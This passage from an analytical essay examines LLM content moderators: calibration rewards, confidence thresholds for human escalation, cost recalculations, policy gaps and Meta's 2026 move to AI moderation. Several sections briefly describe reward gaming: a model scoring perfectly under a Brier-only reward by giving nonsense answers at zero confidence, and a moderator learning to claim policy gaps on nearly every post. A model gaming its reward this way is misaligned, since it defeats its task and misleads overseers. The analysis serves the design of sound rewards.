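Exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 0.08 when the verdict is right but costs an extra 0.32 when it is wrong, which is too much for a 70% chance to make up. In general, if the true probability is p and the stated one is s, the average score is

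(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on s, so the only way to lower the average is to move s towards p.

If the penalty were the unsquared gap between stated confidence and outcome, a moderator whose verdict had a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.0. A moderator trained on that penalty would learn to state certainty whenever its verdict was more likely right than wrong.

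### Adding the Brier score to the reward for accuracy

A reward based on the Brier score alone has a loophole. A model can output nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a question-answering model this way, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their own method subtracts the Brier score from the ordinary reward for accuracy:

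reward = c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.25 at 50%. When s equals p, the average reward works out at p², which rises with p. The best response is therefore the answer most likely to be right, together with its true probability.

With two verdicts, the accuracy term in the reward determines which one the moderator gives. If "remove" has a 95% chance of being right, answering "remove" with 95% confidence and answering "keep" with 5% confidence have the same average Brier score. Adding the accuracy term gives the first answer an average reward of 0.90 and the second almost 0.

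Not every scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit and can exceed the point awarded for a right answer. Damani and colleagues compared the two on a game in which the model predicts the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Under the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 in nearly every round. Under the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right. The logarithmic score did not cause this problem on ordinary questions.

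For the main experiment, the researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model practised on many it could not reliably answer.

The table gives three results for each method. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

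| Training | HotpotQA: right (%) / calibration error / ranking | Six other datasets: right (%) / calibration error / ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3 / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0 / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9 / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Accuracy reward, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0 / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9 / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 62.1 / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2 / 0.21 / 0.68 |

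Adding the Brier term to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained on accuracy alone to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the Brier term skipped this analysis, its error was still only 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long.

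On the six unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points. A moderator with such a gap might state 95% confidence in verdicts that are right 74% of the time, and a platform with a 90% threshold would act on all of them. New slang, events and rules keep bringing moderators unfamiliar posts, so this figure is probably the better guide to how they would perform in use.

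Good calibration also does not guarantee useful escalation. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score would be about 0.235, and the model trained with the Brier term scored only modestly better, at 0.21. With the same training, OLMo 2 scored 0.24 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.28, no better than the constant guess. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, their method and the second model that predicts errors had the same calibration error, 0.10, but the second model ranked errors better (0.78 against 0.67).

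*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found the same weakness in moderation. On a hate-speech test, the model Laya had a competitive Brier score, but its confidence did little to separate right decisions from wrong ones. Another model, Jev, was consistently more accurate on its high-confidence cases than overall, so its confidence could help select which cases to review.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they made it answer every question and state a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. The comparison is unfair to this model because it had never been trained to state a confidence. Still, the result shows that a model trained to abstain at one threshold cannot simply switch to another later. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier method by also using the confidence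 that a model states while reasoning.

### Confidence from token probabilities

A platform that can't retrain its model can use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdict tokens as a measure of confidence. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open models flag or pass about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident. Dividing the log-odds of each verdict, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a constant fitted on labelled examples reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This constant, called the temperature, was 2.7 for OLMo 2, which turns a confidence of 95% into 75%, and 9.0 for Llama 3.1, which turns it into 58%.

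Dividing every log-odds by the same number leaves the verdicts and their ranking by confidence unchanged, so the correction cannot improve the choice of cases for review. Hu tested that choice by removing the least confident half of the items. Gemma 2's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% overall. OLMo 2's error rate fell only from 32% to 25%, even though its calibration error before the correction was among the lowest.

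The models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities in all six cases, but the token probabilities ranked errors better. A platform may not be able to choose between them, since an interface can hide the token probabilities, as GPT-5.4 mini's does.

Written reasoning causes another difficulty because it pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1. To counter this, Liu and colleagues averaged over several sampled lines of reasoning. On one of Meta's tasks, this raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision by about five percentage points, and the benefit levelled off at around four samples. Four samples take roughly four times as much computing as one.

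### LLM Performance Predictors, step by step

Bachar and colleagues' system combines token probabilities with stated confidence. The moderator reads the post and the policy, then outputs a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "inconclusive evidence" or 3 for "inconclusive definition". Using one digit makes it easy to read the answer's probability the same way for every model. In the same response, the moderator states a confidence from 0 to 100 and picks one of five bands from "very low" to "very high".

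This is not quite a compulsory verdict, because the digits 2 and 3 are not verdicts. But neither digit sends a post to a reviewer on its own. A later step weighs it with the other clues to whether the output is right.

Next, a program looks up the probability of each digit the moderator could have output. Suppose the probabilities are 70% for "yes", 20% for "no", 6% for "inconclusive evidence" and 4% for "inconclusive definition". The highest probability is 70%, and the margin between the top two is 50 percentage points. The entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is 1.25 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 2.4 equally likely options.

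A ridge regression then combines these measures into a weighted sum. It penalises large weights, which keeps the result stable even though the measures overlap. The researchers fitted it to about 3,500 judgements on text, and separately to about 800 on videos, all with known right answers. A final adjustment converts the sum into an estimated probability that the output is right, and the system escalates any post for which that probability falls below a threshold.

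The system was tested on two datasets. One contains 1,680 English texts that OpenAI labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other contains 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. The nine moderators included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3, all since replaced by newer models.

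On text, the combined estimate ranked errors better than any single token measure for all seven models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o mini, from 0.84 to 0.93, and negligible for GPT-4o, which stayed at about 0.91. On videos, the combined estimate beat the best single measure for only three of the nine models, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the score fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Each video test set had only 45 errors, so small differences mean little. The system escalated between 16% and 26% of the text judgements and between 5% and 27% of the videos, depending on the model.

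All of these results come from moderators that answered directly, because step-by-step reasoning had made calibration worse. That is a drawback for this approach, since written reasoning is central to the training that Liu and colleagues used to improve their moderators' verdicts.

### Recalculating the savings

The reported savings are too large because the cost formula behind them counts each caught error twice. The published figures are enough to correct them.

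Let A be the cost of accepting every verdict, R the bill for reviews and C the reported cost. A is the cost of the missed errors plus the cost of the caught ones. C is the cost of the missed errors, minus the cost of the caught ones, plus R. Adding A and C cancels the caught errors, so the plain cost, meaning missed errors plus reviews, is

(A + C + R)/2.

For GPT-4o mini on the text dataset, A is 127 dollars, C is 38 and R is about 80, so the plain cost is about 123 dollars. The same arithmetic gives the number of errors caught. The third and fifth columns below come from this recalculation and do not appear in the paper.

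| Rule for GPT-4o mini | Reviews | Errors caught, of 150 | Reported cost ($) | Plain cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 0 | 0 | 127 | 127 |
| Best single measure (margin between the top two) | 331 | 103 | 132 | 219 |
| Combined estimate | 148 | 100 | 38 | 123 |

The saving over accepting every verdict is about 4 dollars, not the 89 dollars that the reported costs imply. A review costs 0.64 times as much as an error in this business, so reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. Under the combined estimate, 100 of the 148 were wrong, or 68%, which is just above that threshold. For the other six models on text, the plain cost is between 128 and 164 dollars, so accepting every verdict would have been at least as cheap. The same was true for all nine models on videos.

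The evidence supports the method better than it supports the claim about its cost. For GPT-4o mini, the combined estimate caught almost as many errors as the best single measure with fewer than half the reviews. That advantage would be valuable on a platform where errors are more expensive. If an error cost 10 and a review 1, accepting every verdict would cost 1,500, using the single measure 801, and using the combined estimate 648. Retuning the threshold for those costs could reduce the totals further.

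### Setting the threshold on held-out posts

If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the platform could calculate its threshold directly from the losses assigned to errors and reviews. They rarely are, so it should check the threshold on posts with known answers that were not used in training. Suppose it has 1,000 such posts, each error has a loss of 10, and reviewers are always right. The last two columns show the total loss for two different values of the loss per review.

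| Escalate below | Reviews | Errors left | Loss if a review costs 1 | Loss if a review costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 66 | 660 | 660 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 38 | 460 | 540 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 23 | 410 | 590 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 14 | 440 | 740 |

At a review price of 1, the best threshold is 0.90. If the price doubles, it falls to 0.80, and the platform can see this from its existing records.

The choice between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 depends on the 120 posts with a confidence in that range. Nine of the verdicts on these posts (7.5%) are wrong, which is below the 10% at which a review breaks even. But with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. A cautious platform would choose 0.95 until it had more labels, at an extra loss of 30 per thousand posts on the present estimate.

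A margin of this kind also helps because the threshold that looks best on one set of posts has usually benefited from luck, so it tends to do worse on the next set. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this with 16 AI systems that audited 750 medical cases and stated a confidence in each finding. They divided the cases in half and set a target for the share of cases that system and reviewer together should get right, assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time. On the first half, they chose the threshold that met the target with the fewest reviews. They then tested it on the second half without changing it, and it passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound was above the target.

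Across a range of targets, 46% of the thresholds passed. When the researchers required each threshold to beat its target by five percentage points on the first half, 95% passed, but this margin requires more reviews. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to reviewers but failed at a target of 76%, because its estimated 76.2% was too close to the target to allow for chance variation. To pass, it would have needed to send about 32%.

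A model that reports few distinct confidence values also leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could meet the same target only by sending every case to a reviewer. A platform would have the same problem with a moderator that reports 95% confidence for most posts.

The held-out posts should contain violations about as often as real traffic does. Half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful, so it is useful for comparing models but unsuitable for setting a live threshold. If a moderator calibrated on such a set gives a post a 90% probability of violation, the true probability is about 32% on a platform where 5% of posts violate the policy, assuming that violating and harmless posts otherwise look the same in both places. Bachar and colleagues removed some correctly judged cases to balance their data, so a platform that copies their method should recalibrate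 on an untouched sample before using the probabilities.

Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that need only a new calculation from those that need new evidence. If review costs or the target change, the old records are enough to choose a new threshold. If the model or the kind of cases it handles changes materially, the system has to run again and repeat the whole evaluation procedure. For a moderator, a policy edit is the second kind of change, because it can make correct verdicts wrong without changing the stated confidence.

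## The case for escalating disputed and uncovered content

A moderation model can be well calibrated and 97% confident in its verdict on a post that the policy doesn't settle. A three-way reward and a confidence threshold would both let that verdict stand, because both treat escalation as protection against the model's mistakes. On another view, some posts need a human reviewer however confident the model is. If the policy doesn't cover a post, or its values conflict, someone with authority has to decide, and that decision becomes a rule for later posts.

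*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues for this view. Easy cases have clear answers, and users can expect the platform to reach them quickly and accurately. In hard cases people reasonably disagree, so users can instead expect a reasoned explanation and a say in the process. The article cites the US Supreme Court's 43 free-speech decisions over twenty years, of which 26 had a dissent and seven were five to four. These figures show that experts with the same facts and law often disagree. The Court takes mostly hard cases, so its record can't be used to estimate how common they are on a platform, where the article accepts that most cases are easy. The article concludes that language models are more useful for identifying hard cases than for deciding them. Kath and colleagues divide the work the same way, with the model pointing the reviewer to the relevant policy clauses.

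### What "probability of being right" means without a right answer

Suppose 60% of reviewers would remove the comedian's joke about her own ethnic group. A calibrated moderator's stated confidence in "remove" then depends on how the platform produced the training labels.

| Source of the label | Calibrated confidence in "remove" |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% |
| Majority of 5 reviewers | 68% |
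| Majority of 101 reviewers | 98% |

With a threshold of 0.9, a moderator trained on labels from the largest panel would remove the joke automatically, while moderators trained on labels from the other two panels would escalate it. Yet the joke and the reviewers' opinions are the same in every row. The percentages are predictions of how a panel will vote, not the probability that removing the joke is right.

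On a factual question, the rise from 60% to 98% would reflect real knowledge. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that when independent judges make random errors, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. The majority's share of the votes therefore understates the probability that its answer is correct. But the reviewers of the joke aren't making random errors about a fact, so a larger panel would only measure their split more precisely.

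Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that checking a model's confidence against the majority's answer is unsound when people disagree. They instead compare the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers. *Express Your Doubts* objects that this confuses the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that it is correct. A platform can accept both points by treating a predicted 60–40 split as a good reason to suspect a dispute, but not as the probability of error that the cost threshold requires.

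Past labels can also hide a policy gap. Before anyone notices that the rules on nicotine advertising and on quitting smoking conflict, reviewers might remove 97% of advertisements for nicotine pouches as a way to quit, because the ban comes first in the document. With the reward values used earlier, removing these posts earns an average of 0.85, against 0.5 for escalating them. The moderator learns to remove them, and its 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated against the labels. If the reviewers had split 70–30, removal would have earned −0.5 and the moderator would have learned to escalate. Rewards based on past labels can therefore expose a gap when reviewers guessed differently, but when nearly all of them made the same guess, the moderator learns to copy it. Nobody with authority chose to remove these advertisements, and the platform cannot give the advertiser a good reason for the removal,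 though users may be content with the consistency.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room there is for such guesses in two datasets of human preferences used to train chatbots. GPT-4o judged which of two responses each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs, and on others none of them favoured either response. Even when the principles agreed, annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Reward models trained on these choices in the study went against the principles about 22% and 13% of the time, so they had learned much of the annotators' behaviour along with the principles. These rates probably overstate arbitrary choice, because neither dataset was built around these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged what some of them required.

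### Who may fill a gap

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner et al., 2025) describes how large platforms divide up human review. Frontline reviewers make most of the human decisions, and platforms largely forbid them to use discretion. Policy writers give them a nearly black-and-white code so that different reviewers reach the same verdict and a classifier can learn to predict it. The code often includes instructions on when to escalate. Escalation and policy teams can consider a rule's purpose, but they work slowly and see only a tiny fraction of posts.

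A moderator achieves little by sending a post that the policy doesn't cover to the ordinary review queue, because the reviewer has the same policy text and no authority to add to it. She can pass the post on or guess, and that guess may later be used as a training label. Policy gaps need their own route to someone who can change the policy. Bachar and colleagues' separate output for cases where the definition is inconclusive makes this possible.

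### The case against leaving judgement to a prompt

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that people partly make a rule by applying it. Volunteer moderators discuss edge cases, learn what a rule means in their community and revise it as norms change. If a model applies the rules, the volunteers get less of this practice and lose expertise. They may also start wording their rules to suit the model, which would shape the community's norms around what the model can handle. On centrally run platforms, specialists, reviewers and outside experts work out a policy together, and a prompt then compresses it into one text written for a machine. The platform doesn't fully control how the model applies that text, because the model's developer can set instructions that override it.

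The paper concludes that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement deliberation, since they can't take responsibility for what they decide. It is a short position paper with no experiment, so it leaves open how much expertise communities would lose. The conclusion is also broader than the argument needs, because a community learns nothing from deliberating over the thousandth copy of a spam post. The argument is much stronger for posts whose review would change or clarify a rule, and escalating those keeps people involved where their judgement matters most. But a team that sees only escalated posts won't notice when the model's confident verdicts no longer match the community's norms, so it also needs to read a sample of those verdicts.

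The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites public comments on, among other things, how platforms should route posts and escalate them to people. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is still preparing its guidance. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* after Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced models. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, but worried about language models effectively deciding what people may say without human rights at the centre. They asked for regular audits of real performance, retraining with people involved, independent oversight and published test results.

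CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the Board that language models could free human teams for complex cases. It also warned about coded language, such as a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A reviewer who recognises the code can apply the existing hate speech rule, so this kind of post doesn't require a new one.

### Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis

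A moderator can be confident about a disputed post, so a platform needs a way to find disputes that doesn't rely on confidence. *Knowing When to Escalate* uses a method called Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis. Five copies of one model judge the same post, each prompted to emphasise a different concern: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy writes down how it interprets the post, which considerations matter and how it weighs them, then gives its verdict.

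A program converts each justification into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then averages the similarity of all ten pairs of justifications. The reasons count as similar if the average is at least 0.72, a cut-off the researchers chose using 200 separate posts. The verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match. The researchers applied this method to 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps every annotator's rating. Human disagreement in the table is the spread of those ratings, scaled from 0 to 1.

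| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

The method flags a post for human review when the agents notice the same features but reach different verdicts, which is called convergent disagreement. One such post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we built". The agents all mentioned the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context. Those concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it. A better model might not resolve this conflict, because the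 verdict depends on which value comes first. In divergent disagreement, the agents interpret the post differently, so more context or a better model might help. When the verdicts agree, the platform can consider deciding automatically.

People disagreed more about posts with convergent agreement than about posts on which the agents agreed for different reasons, even though convergent agreement should in theory be the safest state for automation. With only 41 posts, this could be chance, but all five copies could also share a blind spot.

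The main test was to find the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement. The method's ranking score (AUROC) was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence, 0.66 for the split in the five verdicts and 0.68 for the similarity of the reasons alone. A supervised classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement scored 0.73. The method's four states did nearly as well without those labels, but scored only 0.04 higher than the similarity measure they are built on. The advantage over that measure disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt.

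The agents' verdicts disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform couldn't escalate every disagreement. The method's reported F1 score of 0.59 fits a rule that escalates only the 127 convergent disagreements, since escalating all 762 could score at most about 0.49. On that reading, about 111 of the 127 escalated posts were among the 250 most disputed, so reviewers would seldom waste their time, but they would never see the other 139, more than half of the 250.

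All five agents in a panel run on the same model, so different prompts can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Panels built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 gave similar results, but nobody tested a mixed panel. A more serious limit is that human disagreement is only a proxy for the need for review, and the method doesn't show whether that disagreement comes from a conflict of values. The study didn't test whether professional reviewers would make better decisions on the escalated posts. The method also wouldn't reliably find policy gaps. If no rule covers a new kind of cruel prank, all five agents may still choose "remove" for the same reason.

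Disagreement among models can help identify gaps in a written policy. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared the responses of twelve models to more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. When the models disagreed strongly, their responses broke the written specifications for chatbots 5 to 13 times as often. By examining the disagreements, the researchers found contradictions and vague passages in the specifications.

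### From an escalated post to a policy clause

Suppose the moderator escalates the advertisement for nicotine pouches to the policy team. In a short note, it quotes the two conflicting rules and asks whether the exception for quitting covers sellers. The team decides that it doesn't, removes the advertisement, and drafts a clause: "The exception for quitting does not cover advertisements by companies that sell nicotine products."

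Chakrabarti and colleagues have a method for testing such a draft, called binocular labelling. A language model rewrites the policy without changing its meaning, and a labelling system applies both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts whose labels differ, and clarify the policy wherever its wording caused the difference. They repeat this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. For the nicotine clause, the mismatches might include posts by influencers who are paid to promote pouches but don't sell them. The team could then extend the clause to anyone paid to promote the product.

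When the team adds the clause to the prompt, it must also update the training labels. In the earlier reward table, escalating this advertisement and naming the conflict earned 0.9. Now that a rule covers the advertisement, removing it should earn 1 and escalating it 0.5. If the team keeps the old "uncovered" label, further training will teach the moderator to keep escalating a case that the team has already decided.

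A ruling can also guide later decisions without a new clause. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with a library of past cases. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. If none is, the post goes to a human reviewer, so escalation depends on whether the platform has already decided a similar case. Staff can change later decisions by relabelling past cases, without retraining a model.

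The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which got a different label after a policy change. The system's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The comparison favours the case library because it received the new labels, while the fine-tuned model apparently had no further training. If the changes were spread evenly, staff also had to relabel about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases, far more than a single ruling. Voting can also hide a conflict between rules. If the nicotine advertisement resembles nine banned advertisements and seven permitted posts about quitting, the system removes it without sending it to a reviewer.

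### Whether every hard case is a gap

Critics can object that a moderator could call any hard case a policy gap. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) quotes a legal maxim that supports this objection: "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". When five models applied 56 rules written for chatbots, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules. Moderation policies are usually more exact, but treating every disagreement as a gap would still overwhelm the policy team.

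A carelessly designed reward would make this worse. If every escalation that claims a gap earns 0.9, a verdict is the better choice only when the moderator's confidence is above 0.98, instead of 0.9. The moderator would learn to claim gaps in almost every case.

To make the claim testable, he and his colleagues had one model judge each conversation in twelve ways, each based on a method that courts use to interpret laws, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all twelve judgements match, to 1, when they split evenly. They counted a case as highly ambiguous at 0.9 or above, which requires at least four of the twelve judgements to differ from the rest. They then had a model reword five ambiguous rules, and average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

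A claimed gap in a moderation policy should therefore produce strong disagreement under the current wording and much less once someone adds a clause. Some claims will fail this test because the policy needs only an instruction on how to read it. When He and colleagues told five models to use the same method of interpretation, the models usually disagreed less, even though the rule had not changed.

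The reward can then depend on the result of the test. An escalation without a claim earns 0.5, a confirmed gap adds 0.4, and a rejected claim subtracts 0.4. Claiming a gap therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of confirmation is above one half. A moderator that is only unsure can escalate without making a claim.

The policy team should have the final say on whether a gap is real, because a rewrite can produce agreement by weakening the rule. One original rule required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule requires less.

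People can also agree on what a clause means and still disagree about whether it is fair. If the platform adds a clause that allows jokes about one's own ethnic group, the comedian's joke may stay up under all twelve readings, while half of the reviewers still think it should come down. The platform had to choose between values when it wrote the clause. *Content Moderation by LLM* warns that a single standard imposes one set of values on people from many cultures.

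## The case for automatic decisions corrected on appeal

Escalation improves a decision only if the reviewer is more likely than the model to get it right. If models err less often than reviewers, escalating a post delays the decision and makes it more likely to be wrong. On this view, the model should decide every post immediately. People should handle appeals, in which users challenge decisions, and audits, in which experts check samples of past decisions for recurring faults. Chakrabarti and colleagues also argue that online content is so repetitive that very few posts are worth examining carefully.

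### When a reviewer makes the decision worse

Whether this view is right depends on the cost threshold with reviewer error. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, escalating a post is worthwhile only when the moderator's chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewer's by more than ten percentage points. Full automation can therefore be justified even if the moderator is slightly worse than reviewers, provided the gap stays below ten points on every kind of post the platform could identify in advance.

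An average over all posts can't show whether that condition holds. Suppose a platform receives 900 easy posts and 100 hard ones. The moderator would make 52 mistakes on all 1,000 and reviewers would make 60, so the moderator would make 13% fewer. The table shows two ways the reviewers' 60 mistakes could be spread between easy and hard posts. In the last column, each error has a loss of 10 and each review a loss of 1.

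| Who decides | Mistakes on easy posts | Mistakes on hard posts | Loss if reviewers take only the hard posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 18 | 34 | – |
| Reviewers, first case | 45 | 15 | 430 |
| Reviewers, second case | 35 | 25 | 530 |

In both cases, the moderator makes 13% fewer mistakes overall than the reviewers, and deciding everything automatically has a loss of 520. In the first case, escalating the hard posts lowers the loss by 90 because reviewers make fewer than half as many mistakes as the moderator on those posts. In the second case, reviewers are still better on the hard posts, but correcting nine mistakes lowers the loss by 90 and the reviews add 100.

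### Meta's shift in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside vendors. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation that broke its rules as review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60%. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

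By June, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The models had learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Critics inside the company said that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few ways of measuring performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

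Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, and find 10% more actual violations. Meta doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is hard to know how good that is. A 13% reduction could mean 52 mistakes per thousand decisions instead of 60, or 261 instead of 300. If reviewers catch half of all violations, a system that finds 10% more catches 55%. Meta also doesn't say who judged which decisions were mistakes, or how the results varied by language, policy and difficulty.

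The mix of posts in a test can greatly change how accurate a model's flags appear. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama 4 with the policy of the social network Bluesky. The model's flags were correct 87% of the time on posts that had already been moderated but only 30% of the time on random posts, mainly because violations are much rarer among random posts.

Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that platforms reported to the European Union for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but its systems caught only 52% of violations. Both figures can be true because almost all posts are harmless, and leaving each one up counts as a correct decision.

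A good average can also hide consistent mistakes about one group's speech. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use about themselves without hostility. Even the systems that recognised this use reasonably accurately tended to treat it as hateful or toxic.

### What Meta's staff describe

In November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees that point to similar problems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the employees described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. They said the systems often take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get these mistakes fixed. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially with a highly nuanced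 case.

Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims that it enforces them based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless. It repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said that people can appeal.

The employees are unnamed and give no error rates, so their accounts can't disprove Meta's averages. But a system can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more in a particular language or on satire. The employees' complaint about appeals is more serious because this approach depends on appeals to correct the model's mistakes. Meta's reply gives no figures for how many appeals succeed or how long they take.

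### How often reviewers are wrong

Published measurements of professional reviewers are scarce. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewers with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,500 social media videos. The task was brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content advertisers want to avoid. The reviewers had higher F1 scores than the models, although Gemini caught at least as large a share of the risky videos in two of the three categories.

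That is weak evidence about a platform today. The models are old, and the test probably favours people, because professional reviewers also supplied the reference labels and a senior colleague checked a sample of them. More than half of the videos were risky, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

A platform can estimate its own reviewers' error rate from how consistently they decide. If two reviewers judge the same post independently and each is wrong with probability e, they agree with probability

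1 − 2e(1 − e).

If two reviewers agree on 85% of escalated posts, a platform can estimate that each errs on about 8% of them, assuming their mistakes are independent. The true rate is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because none of them knows a piece of slang. This estimate doesn't work for disputed posts, where a disagreement may not be an error.

Reviewers' working conditions also affect the error rate. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman describe overworked moderators with demanding quotas and little time for nuance, and cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to software. A reviewer who sees the model's decision and has a few seconds to judge it may approve it, in which case the platform pays for a review and gets the model's decision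 anyway. Moving the same reviewer to appeals under the same quota wouldn't solve this.

*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on moderation by people and machines together and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. Reviewer error is therefore partly under a platform's control. Before a platform decides to do without reviewers because a model beats hurried ones, it needs to compare the model with trained reviewers who have enough time.

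### What appeals can replace

Appeals can correct mistakes about which the moderator was certain, which no confidence threshold can catch. They also find mistakes more efficiently than random sampling does. Suppose a moderator removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wronged authors appeal and 5% of the others do, reviewers receive about 67 appeals, of which 30% are justified. In a random sample of removals, only 5% would be mistakes. But 30 of the 50 wronged authors never appeal, so their posts stay down.

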